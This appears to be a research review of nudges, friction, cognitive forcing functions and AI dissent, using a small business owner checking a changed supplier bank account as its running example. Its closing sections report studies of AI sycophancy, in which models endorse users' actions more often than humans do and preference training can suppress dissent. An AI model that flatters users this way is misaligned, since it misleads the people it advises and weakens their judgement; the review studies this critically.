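The reanalysis leaves open whether nudges as a whole have an average effect, though its title is easy to misread. The data fit an average effect of zero about as well as they fit some effect. The evidence against an average effect is strong only for information nudges, where the data favour zero by 34 to 1, and moderate for assistance nudges, at 9 to 1. When Maier and colleagues kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the overall average rose to 0.11, with weak evidence that the effect was real.

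A message saying "this account is new" gives the user information, while the pre-selected button changes the structure of the choice. Structural nudges kept more of their effect than other nudges did, although the evidence for them is inconclusive. Other research also favors structural changes. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* cites an analysis of healthy eating in which making good food easier to reach worked better than nutrition labels, and most of the success of Chrome's redesigned certificate warning came from its layout.

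### Why government trials found less

DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided the problem of missing studies by obtaining the full records of two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas in public services, so failed trials were included. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that in the units' 126 trials, which covered 23 million people, nudges raised the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged by an average of 1.4 percentage points. In trials from academic journals, the average gain was 8.7 points.

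DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to selective publication combined with small samples. Suppose a nudge adds 1.4 points, and a small trial measures it with a standard error of 5 points. The result will be statistically significant only if the trial shows a gain of about 10 points or more. If journals publish only significant gains, readers will see only gains of that size from a nudge that adds 1.4.

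The government figure is the better estimate of what a typical letter or reminder achieves at scale. We can infer little from it about the "verify first" button, because DellaVigna and Linos excluded changes to defaults from their main analysis.

Some critics think no average could help. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, object that such averages include invalid tests and combine results that cannot sensibly be compared. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) gives an example from Mertens and colleagues' data. A cafeteria served larger portions on some days and customers ate more, which produced a *d* of 3.08. This was so high partly because everyone who cleared their plate got the same score, which reduced the standard deviation. For the calories in the whole meal, *d* was about 0.80, and it is unclear how either figure would apply to a payment screen.

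Replication Index also disputes the correction itself. About 91% of the published estimates are positive. The correcting models assume that true effects form a symmetrical bell curve, so a centre near zero implies many unpublished negative results. But the data would look much the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired. Replication Index therefore prefers to average only the effects in the intended direction, which gives 0.26 under Maier and colleagues' model.

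The first point is a good one, and Maier and colleagues themselves say that some nudges may work even where the average effect is zero. The 0.26 is less helpful because the positive half of any bell curve has a positive average, even if nudges backfire as often as they succeed. A designer doesn't know beforehand which half a new nudge will fall into.

Wider research also doesn't yet show which nudges designers should pick. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses that found no reliable way to predict where nudges succeed and rated most of those meta-analyses as poor in quality. Boosts don't have clearly larger effects either. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and boosts. The average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction, with large differences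 that the researchers could not explain. A company will therefore have to test its button on its own users to find out whether it works.

### How long do the effects last?

A nudge that stays on the screen can keep working as long as people still respond to it, but it is harder to know whether its effect lasts after it is removed. Mehic (2026), in *How Effective is Nudging in the Long Run?*, analysed nudges towards environmentally friendly behaviour and found significant effects up to 60 days after the nudges ended, though the effects weakened over time.

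Some of the largest experiments on brief prompts took place on social media. An accuracy prompt asks people to consider whether news is true, usually by having them judge an unrelated headline. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) pooled 20 of the group's own experiments, with 26,863 participants. The prompts reduced people's intentions to share false headlines by 10% relative to the control group. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested such prompts as advertisements in a trial with 33 million Facebook users. Among people who had recently shared misinformation, the proportion who did so again in the next hour fell by 2.6%. The difference between the two effects resembles the gap between academic and government trials, although the first study measured intentions to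 share and the second measured actual sharing.

Prompts to reconsider a hostile message come closer to what an assistant would do, because they appear just before the user sends it. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2022) tested one on Twitter in *Reconsidering Tweets*. Users who were prompted when about to post an offensive tweet went on to post 6% fewer offensive tweets than the control group. Part of the reduction came from users later starting fewer offensive tweets, so the prompt may have taught some of them what would trigger it.

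Boosts against misinformation are meant to teach people a skill they keep. One such boost, inoculation, warns people that someone may mislead them and shows them weakened examples of the tricks they may face. Herzog and Hertwig report that short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false dichotomies helped people recognise manipulation, both in controlled experiments and on YouTube. But the skill fades. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens et al., 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people. Texts and videos could remain effective for a month, while the effect of games wore off sooner. Refreshers that strengthened people's memory of the lesson made the effects last longer.

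Media-literacy training has a similar record. Guess and colleagues (2020) gave people tips for spotting false news. The tips improved people's ability to tell false news from mainstream news by 26.5% in the United States and 17.5% in a highly educated sample in India. Several weeks later, the improvement was still measurable in the United States but not in India.

The most durable result in this literature comes from teaching statistics. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught people to turn probabilities into counts, as in the example of the 10,000 prescriptions, to solve problems such as how likely a patient with certain symptoms is to have a disease. The training took less than two hours, and performance had not dropped after 15 weeks.

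That study gave people problems to solve, but the workshop owner has to remember to use the rule on a busy Friday without being prompted. Herzog and Hertwig acknowledge that very few studies have followed boosts over the long term and few have shown effects outside the laboratory. They suggest teaching a boost together with a plan for when to use it. The owner might decide in advance, "If an invoice shows a new account, I will phone the number in our own records before I open the payment screen." An assistant could also remind the owner of the rule every month or so, which the inoculation results suggest would help.

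### When does friction become sludge?

Critics of nudging call it paternalistic, because someone else decides what is good for people and arranges their choices to suit. This objection applies more strongly to friction than to most nudges, because friction works by making something harder, while Thaler and Sunstein, who popularised nudging, require a nudge to be "easy and cheap to avoid". Researchers call needless friction sludge. A familiar example is a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel.

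The same screen can be protection or sludge, depending on whom it slows. A payment service that asks for a phone call before money goes to a new account may stop a fraud, but if it asks only when the customer is moving money to a competitor, it is serving its own interests. A useful check is whether the friction stops bad actions more often than good ones. The moving highlight passed this check in the experiment with the fake Silverlight box, but lengthening the delay from five to ten seconds in a later experiment did not.

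Disclosure is one reply to the charge of paternalism. The assistant could say, "We chose 'verify first' because most payment fraud involves a changed account." Hertwig argues that public officials should not use a nudge they could not defend in public, and the same standard would suit software companies. Disclosure also seems to do little to weaken a nudge. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours, but not on whether they are told about the nudge. The evidence covers a narrow range of cases, though, and Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) call for more varied research in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*.

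Disclosure also answers only part of the objection. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff point out that people may notice a default without understanding how it affects what they do. If disclosed nudges work as well as hidden ones, that could be because people agree with them or because knowing about a default does little to weaken its effect.

A second reply is that people can easily opt out. This is true of the button, since "pay now" is right beside it. But Hertwig notes that a choice can be easy to reverse in theory but hard in practice, especially for people who are short of time or mental energy. If a default relies on inertia, its designer cannot count on people to opt out whenever the default is wrong for them. Herzog and Hertwig mention a partial remedy called "nudge plus", which prompts people to reflect before nudging them. In one experiment, researchers asked people whether they would pledge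 to eat more sustainably and then pre-selected the greenest meal. This raised intentions to order sustainable food more than any other method tested, although the food delivery service was hypothetical.

The most convincing reply is to let people choose their own friction, which Herzog and Hertwig call self-nudging. Their example is one sec, an app that makes users wait a few seconds before opening apps they have said they want to use less. After six weeks, people opened those apps 57% less often and were more satisfied with their use of social media. People who install such an app already want to change, so the same pause would probably do less for someone whose employer imposed it.

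The workshop owner could also tell the assistant to hold every payment above $5,000 to a new account until the next morning. This is hard to call paternalistic, since the owner made the rule. But if the owner can cancel the rule in two clicks, they may do so when a fraudster is demanding urgent payment. Making the rule take a day to switch off would address this, provided the owner agreed to the delay in advance and could still release a genuine emergency payment.

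### What boosts ask of people

The objection mostly doesn't apply to boosts, because people notice when they are being taught a rule and remain free to ignore it. Boosts also protect people from the designer. Hertwig cites a game-theoretical analysis in which policymakers choose not to cure a bias, even when curing it would be in everyone's immediate interest, because they may want to exploit it later. A company that sells an assistant could have a similar reason to keep the fraud check inside its product, since an owner who knows the rule needs the assistant a little less.

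A boost takes effort because people must learn something, remember it and recognise when it applies. Herzog and Hertwig warn that this may favour people with more education or fewer troubles. Busy employees gave little attention to optional phishing lessons. Learning one rule about bank details takes little effort, but an assistant that handles contracts, taxes and passwords would soon have dozens of rules to teach, and nobody will learn them all.

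Teaching can also shift blame onto the people being taught. Herzog and Hertwig describe how the fossil fuel lobby promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint to draw attention away from regulation. A payment company could do something similar by offering customers a short course on fraud and then blaming every loss on their failure to apply it. The company should build checks into the product for dangers that software can detect reliably. The owner has limited patience for lessons, so they are better used for frauds that reach the workshop by other routes, such as a phone call from someone who claims to be the supplier.

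## Does making people think first reduce overreliance on AI?

A lesson about fraud only helps if people remember it when the invoice arrives. A cognitive forcing function makes them think at that moment, for example by asking the workshop owner to explain how they confirmed the new account.

The idea comes from medicine, where many diagnostic errors are made by doctors who know enough but put the facts together badly. Medical forcing functions therefore interrupt the decision, for example with a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" or a requirement to rule out an alternative explicitly. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites studies in which such interruptions improved diagnoses more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand.

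Researchers tried making people think first because explanations of AI advice had disappointed them. Designers had hoped people would notice when an AI system's stated reasons were bad. But checking every explanation is hard work, and people seem to treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent.

### An experiment with carbohydrates

In an online study, Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people photographs of meals. For each meal, participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates to remove and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, with about ten options for each choice. A simulated AI system suggested an answer and gave reasons. For a quarter of the meals, it wrongly suggested removing an ingredient that was already low in carbohydrates.

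Some people saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, which required them to decide for themselves before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. A comparison group had no AI. The table covers the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the suggestion when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
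| Chose correctly when the suggestion was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three forcing designs reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people who used them still did much worse than people who had no AI. The designs did not differ significantly from each other, so a plain delay may work about as well as having people decide before they see the AI's answer.

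Across all meals, the forcing designs made almost no difference. When the AI's suggestion was right, the averages imply that people chose correctly for about 72% of meals if they saw the suggestion immediately, and about 67% with a forcing design. That gap could be due to chance, but it suggests that forcing designs also led people to turn down some good advice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) interpret the experiment the same way in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*.

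### How overreliance can fall without better decisions

Suppose an assistant gives 100 recommendations to pay or hold an invoice, and 75 of them are right. The table shows what an owner might do with and without a forcing function.

| | Accepts, no forcing | Rejects, no forcing | Accepts, with forcing | Rejects, with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right (75)** | 72 | 3 | 66 | 9 |
| **Advice is wrong (25)** | 20 | 5 | 14 | 11 |

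Without forcing, the owner makes 72 + 5 = 77 correct decisions. With forcing, the owner makes 66 + 11 = 77. Overreliance has fallen from 80% of the wrong recommendations to 56%, but underreliance has risen from 4% of the right ones to 12%. If *p* is the share of advice that is right, the general rule for a choice between two options is:

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × fall in overreliance − p × rise in underreliance

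Here the net change in accuracy is 0.25 × 24 − 0.75 × 8 = 0. If 95% of the advice were right, overreliance would have to fall by 19 points to offset each one-point rise in underreliance. The more often the assistant is right, the harder it is for a forcing function to improve accuracy, unless it makes people doubt mainly the bad advice.

Accuracy is not always the right goal, however, because a fraudulent payment of $8,400 and a needless phone call each count as one error. An owner who avoids six frauds in exchange for holding six genuine invoices for an hour has done well, even though the number of errors is the same.

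### Who benefits, and who minds?

Participants found the forcing designs more complex than immediate suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. But the average difference in liking was small. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.62 with a forcing design and 3.78 with immediate suggestions, a difference that could be due to chance. They rated working without AI at 3.13.

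Buçinca and colleagues also measured participants' "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy effortful thinking, and split them into a higher and a lower half. In the higher half, the forcing designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions from 77% to 57%. In the lower half, acceptance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, the share who got both choices right rose from 2% to 11% in the higher half and from 3% to 6% in the lower half.

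Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing functions could widen the gap between people who like to think hard and people who don't. The evidence for this is weak, because the groups were small and falls of 20 and 13 points are not far apart. Both groups also got much better at finding the right ingredient to remove. Oddly, only the people who enjoyed thinking liked the forcing designs significantly less, so the researchers suggest that people who enjoy it less might accept stricter designs.

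*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) raises another criticism, which is that these designs still explain only the machine's recommendation once people have done their thinking. In the invoice case, an owner who had stopped to think might then see three reasons to believe that the supplier changed banks and none to suspect that someone had taken over its mailbox. The assistant could instead set out the evidence for both explanations.

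### A second click before the answer

Forcing functions can also discourage people from asking for help they don't need. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 100 people answer 60 multiple-choice questions on US foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology. Participants could press a button to see a language model's answer.

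In the friction group, anyone who had outscored the model on a topic in a short quiz had to click a second time to see its answers on that topic. The second click confirmed that they really wanted to see the model's answer, and the screen showed how many questions out of ten they and the model would typically get right. Of the 53 people in this group, 49 had the extra click for mathematics, 42 for foreign policy, 12 for computer science and none for biology.

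The friction group looked at the model's answers significantly less often, and their accuracy did not change significantly. But they also asked for less help in biology, where nobody had to make the extra click, which Collins and colleagues call a spillover effect. People who read that the model was weak in mathematics may have concluded that it was weak in general. The friction group did give lower estimates of the model's accuracy on every topic, and tended to be more confident in their own answers.

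This spillover could do harm, because nobody had outscored the model in biology and its help was probably most useful there. The experiment can't show whether it does, since it recorded only final answers and not what people would have answered without help. Some participants also clicked out of curiosity or to double-check an answer they already had.

It is also unclear how much the click itself contributed. In the Chrome experiments, a second click that required nothing new of people deterred almost nobody, so the message about the model's accuracy probably accounted for most of the effect. An assistant that displays such a message should name the task it applies to. If it tells the workshop owner only that it makes mistakes with tax codes, the owner may also stop asking it to compare account numbers, which it does well.

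### Questions about an AI's plan

Choosing between four answers is simpler than judging a long piece of work. Many AI tools now show a plan and then a draft based on it. In January 2026, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues published an experiment on whether asking people questions about the plan helps them notice errors. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error that carried over into the draft.

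One group had to pick a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it. Another had to choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only pressed "Proceed". Everyone then gave written feedback, which the researchers checked against the known errors.

People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the "what if" question accepted it most often. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question most effectively reduced overreliance without adding mental load. However, the only significant difference in overreliance was between those two groups. Neither differed significantly from the control group, so the assumptions question may have reduced overreliance, the "what if" question may have increased it, or both.

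The group that saw the assumptions question gave the most accurate feedback in the unadjusted figures. But after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, that group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the control group. Because the two analyses conflict, the experiment doesn't establish that either question is better than a plain "Proceed" button.

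It found no sign that the questions made people reject sound drafts. The control group wrongly rejected them most often, though the differences were not significant. The test was limited because only two tasks had sound drafts, and one of those was a 45-word library notice used as a warm-up.

The questions often led people to inspect steps they had skipped and to return to the source documents, according to separate interviews with 12 people. That is a reasonable first aim for a forcing function, since people have to read a passage before they can find an error in it.

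Requiring more effort from users does not always help, though. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested a tool that checks chatbot conversations for manipulation. 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that the researchers had scripted to steer them, for instance towards a hotel with a lower rating and a higher price. People without the tool followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. A warning that they could simply dismiss reduced this to 53.7%.

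When people also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed 63.0% of the manipulative recommendations, which was not significantly different from either figure. The researchers had expected this version to work best. They suggest that writing a reply may have used up attention people needed to examine the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction. The researchers also scored only manipulative recommendations, so the results can't show whether the warnings made people resist good advice too.

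### Six obstacles in a chatbot

Chen and Gero's August 2026 experiment shows what happens when the friction comes with every message. Two of their designs, the slider and the chatbot that replies only with questions, appeared earlier. The other four worked as follows:

- People had to write at least 20 words, and the reply was at most about half as long as their message.
- People had to draft their own answer before the chatbot replied.
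- The reply was visible only while people held down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys together.
- The chatbot replied with one sentence at a time.

Each of the 24 participants wrote with all six friction designs, with an ordinary chatbot, and alone. Compared with the ordinary chatbot, all six designs raised participants' workload and made them feel that the writing was more their own. On a scale from 1 to 5, ownership averaged 2.0 with the ordinary chatbot, between 3.0 and about 4.3 with the friction designs, and 4.7 for writing alone.

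Five of the six designs significantly improved people's memory of what they had written. The chatbot that only asked questions did best, raising the recall score from 0.38 to 0.78. The design in which people drafted an answer first was the exception. Chen and Gero point out that its chatbot still supplied fairly complete prose after the draft, which people could adopt without reading carefully. If that explains the result, asking the workshop owner for an opinion first will achieve little when the next screen offers a finished answer and an "approve" button.

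Writing without AI beat all six designs on speed, recall and sense of ownership, which raises the question of why anyone should use them. Someone who wants to remember an argument might do better to write without a chatbot. The designs would be more useful if they led to better writing than people produce alone, but the experiment did not compare the quality of the paragraphs. It also did not test overreliance directly, because the tasks asked for opinions on broad topics and had no right answers.

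### How people got around the friction

Some participants met the 20-word minimum without adding any thought. One padded messages with long strings of repeated letters, such as "a a a" and "b b b", although the software was supposed to catch this. Another pasted the chatbot's earlier text back into new messages. A participant who had to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words" called it "not a good trade-off".

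Other workarounds were closer to what the designers wanted. When replies kept disappearing, people asked for shorter ones they could take in at a glance. One person ignored the hidden reply, saying, "I just wrote it myself." That person relied less on the AI, but the friction had not helped them think about its answer.

People most easily evade a rule that measures effort instead of thought, because software can count words but can't easily tell whether they contain an idea. The workshop owner could answer "How did you confirm this account?" with "phoned" in one second, whether or not they had called anyone. The assistant could instead offer to call the supplier's old number itself, so that it can at least confirm that the call took place.

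Experiments may understate how often this would happen in ordinary use. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. Excluding them is sensible in an experiment, but careless people will also use real products. Ghosh and colleagues found that people often examined more assumptions than they had to, but the researchers had offered them a bonus for high-quality feedback.

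### When is checking worth the effort?

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is often a choice and not an unavoidable weakness of human thinking. People weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it, though not always consciously. In a simple version of this account, a person checks when:

q × L > c

Here *q* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *L* is the loss that a check would prevent, and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose a phone call to the supplier costs the workshop owner $20 worth of time. If one changed account in twenty is fraudulent, calling about the $8,400 invoice prevents an expected loss of $420, so the call is worth making. If the owner had to call about every payment of that size, and only one in a thousand was fraudulent, each call would prevent an expected loss of $8.40, less than the $20 it costs, so it would be sensible to skip those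 calls.

The researchers tested the idea with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could catch the mistake by following it.

The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were tedious to solve alone, but not in small or medium ones. It also raised overall accuracy in the largest mazes, so people were not simply rejecting more advice, right or wrong. When the researchers described the same path in words ("left, up, right"), which was much harder to follow, people relied on wrong answers about as often as with no explanation.

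Making mistakes obvious had the largest effect. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

This account helps explain why explanations failed in earlier experiments. Checking an AI's reasons about a plate of food takes roughly as much effort as working out the answer alone, so the explanation saves no work. The account also suggests a weakness in many forcing functions. A 30-second wait or an awkward key combination makes the AI's answer harder to get, but it doesn't make a wrong answer easier to recognise.

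The maze is a favourable case because the explanation always exposed the mistake. A language model can give a fluent and plausible reason for a false claim, and nothing will visibly mark the error. The invoice is closer to the maze than most tasks are, because the assistant can show the old and new account numbers side by side. Career advice offers no comparable check. When designers cannot make checking easy, they may have to rely on questions or on an assistant that argues back.

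### Would the effect last?

None of these experiments ran long enough to show habituation. Buçinca and colleagues' study took 15 minutes on average, and the maze tasks took about 20. The sessions on writing plans and on chatbot friction each lasted about an hour, and Chen and Gero's participants used each design for one paragraph. Collins and colleagues' 60 questions were enough to show that people clicked less, but not whether they would still read the message about the model's accuracy a month later. The app store experiment, by contrast, followed people for three weeks.

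Forcing functions may lose their effect more slowly than ordinary warnings. In Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' tests, designs that made people drag across or retype the changed text kept working after many repetitions. But that text was new, and interacting with it was enough for people to notice the change. Forcing functions usually present the same question each time, and people can learn a stock answer to it.

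The cost-benefit explanation also predicts a cry-wolf effect, because the owner lowers their estimate of *q* each time a call confirms that an account is genuine. A study lasting several months could distinguish this effect from habituation by varying how often the AI is wrong. It would need to record whether people checked the advice and how often they rejected correct advice.

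## When does an assistant's disagreement improve a decision?

Dissent points out the flaw in a plan, whereas a cognitive forcing function leaves the user to find it. Psychologists studying human groups found that disagreement stimulates thought when the dissenter believes what they are saying, but stimulates much less when they have been told to disagree.

A group that wants to test its plan can appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the plan whatever they privately think. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an early experiment on whether this works. Groups of four considered how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. They communicated only by computer, so the researchers could script the messages each person read. All the participants favoured a low award. In some groups, one scripted member made the same arguments for a high award,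 whether as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced sincere dissent had the most ideas of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons to support their original view.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Group members knew that one devil's advocate believed the assigned position and that another did not, but they didn't know the third's real view. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and the dissenter followed the same script in every condition. Only sincere dissent led people to propose more solutions, and the devil's advocate known to believe the position did no better than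 the other two.

These experiments counted thoughts and solutions but did not test whether anyone reached a correct decision. They still show that the same words can have different effects depending on why people think the speaker said them.

### Why does sincerity matter?

One explanation is that sincere disagreement is evidence of a problem. If a colleague who usually approves payments objects to this one, they have probably noticed something, whereas a devil's advocate would have objected anyway. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the devil's advocate who was known to believe the objection still didn't work as well as the sincere dissenter.

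Nemeth's research suggests two other reasons why sincere dissent may work better than role-played dissent. People can't change the mind of someone who is playing a part, so they have less reason to engage with the argument. A sincere dissenter also shows courage by standing alone, which may make others question their own views.

People disagree about whether a language model believes anything, but an assistant can certainly have at least one of these features: its objections can depend on the facts. Suppose 5% of bank account changes are fraudulent, and the assistant objects to 80% of the fraudulent changes and 10% of the honest ones. An objection then raises the probability of fraud from 5% to about 30%. If the assistant objected to every change, the probability would stay at 5%, however good its arguments sounded.

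An assistant can also withdraw an objection when the owner supplies new evidence. It can't show courage in the ordinary sense, since it has no job or friendships to lose.

Many AI devil's advocates object whether or not they find a problem, although software could be designed to object only when it finds one. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) instructs a model to identify the group's favourite job applicant, choose a rival and give strong reasons for preferring the rival. The model may not invent facts, but it has to object even if the group has chosen well. A useful experiment would show everyone the same objection, but tell some people that the assistant objects to every plan and others that it objects only when it finds a problem.

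### Do AI objections make decisions more accurate?

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested AI dissent on questions with known answers. They asked 350 people in 120 small groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. An AI model gave each group a recommendation, which was right in only about 56% of cases on average. In most groups, a second AI, based on GPT-3.5, acted as devil's advocate.

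The devil's advocate had four versions. It challenged either the group's majority or the first AI's recommendation, and it either posted three criticisms at the start or joined the discussion and responded to people's arguments. Only the version that challenged the AI and joined the discussion significantly improved accuracy compared with groups that had no devil's advocate. The gain was at most about seven percentage points.

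This is weak evidence. The *p*-value was 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and four independent comparisons would produce at least one such result by chance nearly a fifth of the time. The successful version also did not significantly reduce how often groups accepted wrong recommendations, its main purpose. On the other hand, although more than half of its objections were mistaken because it opposed every recommendation, groups did not become significantly less likely to follow good advice.

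People did not notice the benefit. Those who used the most accurate version rated their own performance lowest, at 4.1 out of 5. They also found their teammates' contributions less useful than people without a devil's advocate did. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made the discussion uncomfortable. Some participants stopped answering the devil's advocate when it repeated itself, and one wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own".

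An AI objection may also help by making it easier for a junior employee to disagree. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group with an AI devil's advocate said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But participants described the AI's effect on the decisions as subtle, and another junior member thought that if the outcome was the same, the group might as well save its energy.

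### Short critiques and expressions of doubt

Criticism can also accompany each AI suggestion. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, call such criticisms provocations. They asked 24 people to shortlist either charities for a grant or films for a family evening. The software suggested criteria, and half of the participants saw a critique of up to two sentences beside each criterion. One critique was that a more detailed grant proposal does not guarantee success.

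The researchers found signs in interviews and in participants' comments during the task that the critiques had prompted critical thinking. But the critiques had no significant effect on how much people's shortlists differed, how much they reported reflecting or how much they trusted the system. With only six people per task in each group, the study could have missed even a large effect. It could not measure accuracy because the task had no correct shortlist. Participants' experience of the critiques depended partly on whether they could act on them, which is a reason to put a next step beside every objection.

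A larger study from July 2026, *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues), did measure accuracy. Its 98 participants judged whether 40 factual claims were true. After a first guess, they could ask for advice, which came in one of eight styles. Average accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% after it. The table shows four of the styles.

| Style of advice | Effect on accuracy | Other findings |
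|---|---|---|
| Key evidence, stated directly | Significant gain | Fastest |
| Evidence explained step by step | Significant gain, about 22 points | About 12 seconds slower than the direct style |
| Evidence mixed with distracting context | No significant gain | Participants' favourite |
| Questions about what was missing | No gain | About 18 seconds slower than the direct style |

The questions probably did badly because people didn't know the answers. Someone unsure whether Phil Knight founded the sportswear company ASICS learns little from being asked how Nike and ASICS are connected. Chatbots that reply only with questions may help people remember what they wrote, but they don't give them facts they lack.

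Advice containing deliberate absurdities also improved accuracy. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that spotting unreliable advice made people more careful. But the absurd advice often included the correct facts, which might explain the gain. The researchers also wrote the advice by hand and used a different set of five claims for each style, so some styles may have had easier claims. The study is stronger evidence that people need facts than that one style works better than another.

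An assistant can also express doubt without objecting to anything, but models often use vague phrases to do it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found "I'm not sure" 2,338 times and "I'm not entirely sure" 748 times in chat models' responses. Either phrase might make the workshop owner trust the assistant less, but it wouldn't show them what to check, as "I can't confirm that this account belongs to your supplier" would.

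Doubt might also help offset the confidence people gain from advice itself. In Sabouri and colleagues' study, people became more confident after every style of advice, including those that did not make them more accurate.

### How often do assistants side with their users?

Many assistants instead lean towards agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or planned. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. These models were of GPT-4o's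 generation, so the figures may not hold for the latest ones.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own life with either a sycophantic AI or one that disapproved of their actions. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic AI felt about one point more "in the right" and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, participants read a single reply about an imagined dispute, and the effects were larger.

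Giving the AI a warmer or more machine-like tone made no significant difference to these judgements. In one of the experiments, telling people that the reply came from an AI also made no significant difference to them, although people trusted the reply less than when they thought a human had written it.

Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so part of the gap may exist because criticism made people less sure of themselves. In the real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel sure. The imagined disputes are better evidence that people judged worse after flattery, because the forum had found the user to be in the wrong.

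The researchers left out a neutral reply because readers often took it as approval. Similarly, if the assistant prepares the payment without comment, the workshop owner may assume that it has checked the account.

### Why do people prefer agreement?

Participants in these experiments rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. Many called the AI "objective" or "fair" when it was only repeating their own view, so its agreement felt like confirmation from an independent adviser.

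People don't always prefer the assistant that agrees with them most. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants' trust averaged 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced their opinion and 4.56 for one that opposed it. Participants praised the opposing chatbot's reasoning but complained that the chatbot was rigid. An assistant might therefore lose less trust if it acknowledges the case for the user's plan before objecting.

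*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some users valued ChatGPT's support, while others felt its feedback had become meaningless because it would validate any position. An assigned devil's advocate has a similar problem. If an assistant always agrees or always objects, users can't learn anything about the plan from its verdict.

### How training on approval removes dissent

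Developers often train assistants on people's preferences. In a common method, people compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect. Suppose the assistant can either agree or dissent, and people choose the agreeing reply in a share *p* of comparisons. With a standard reward model, and training that fully optimises for it, the result is:

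new odds of agreeing = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Here *β* is the strength of the penalty. If *β* is 0.1 and people prefer agreement in 60% of comparisons, an assistant that originally dissented half the time ends up with odds of agreeing of 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. It dissents less than 2% of the time, even though 40% of comparisons favoured dissent. If people preferred agreement in only 55% of comparisons, it would still dissent only 12% of the time.

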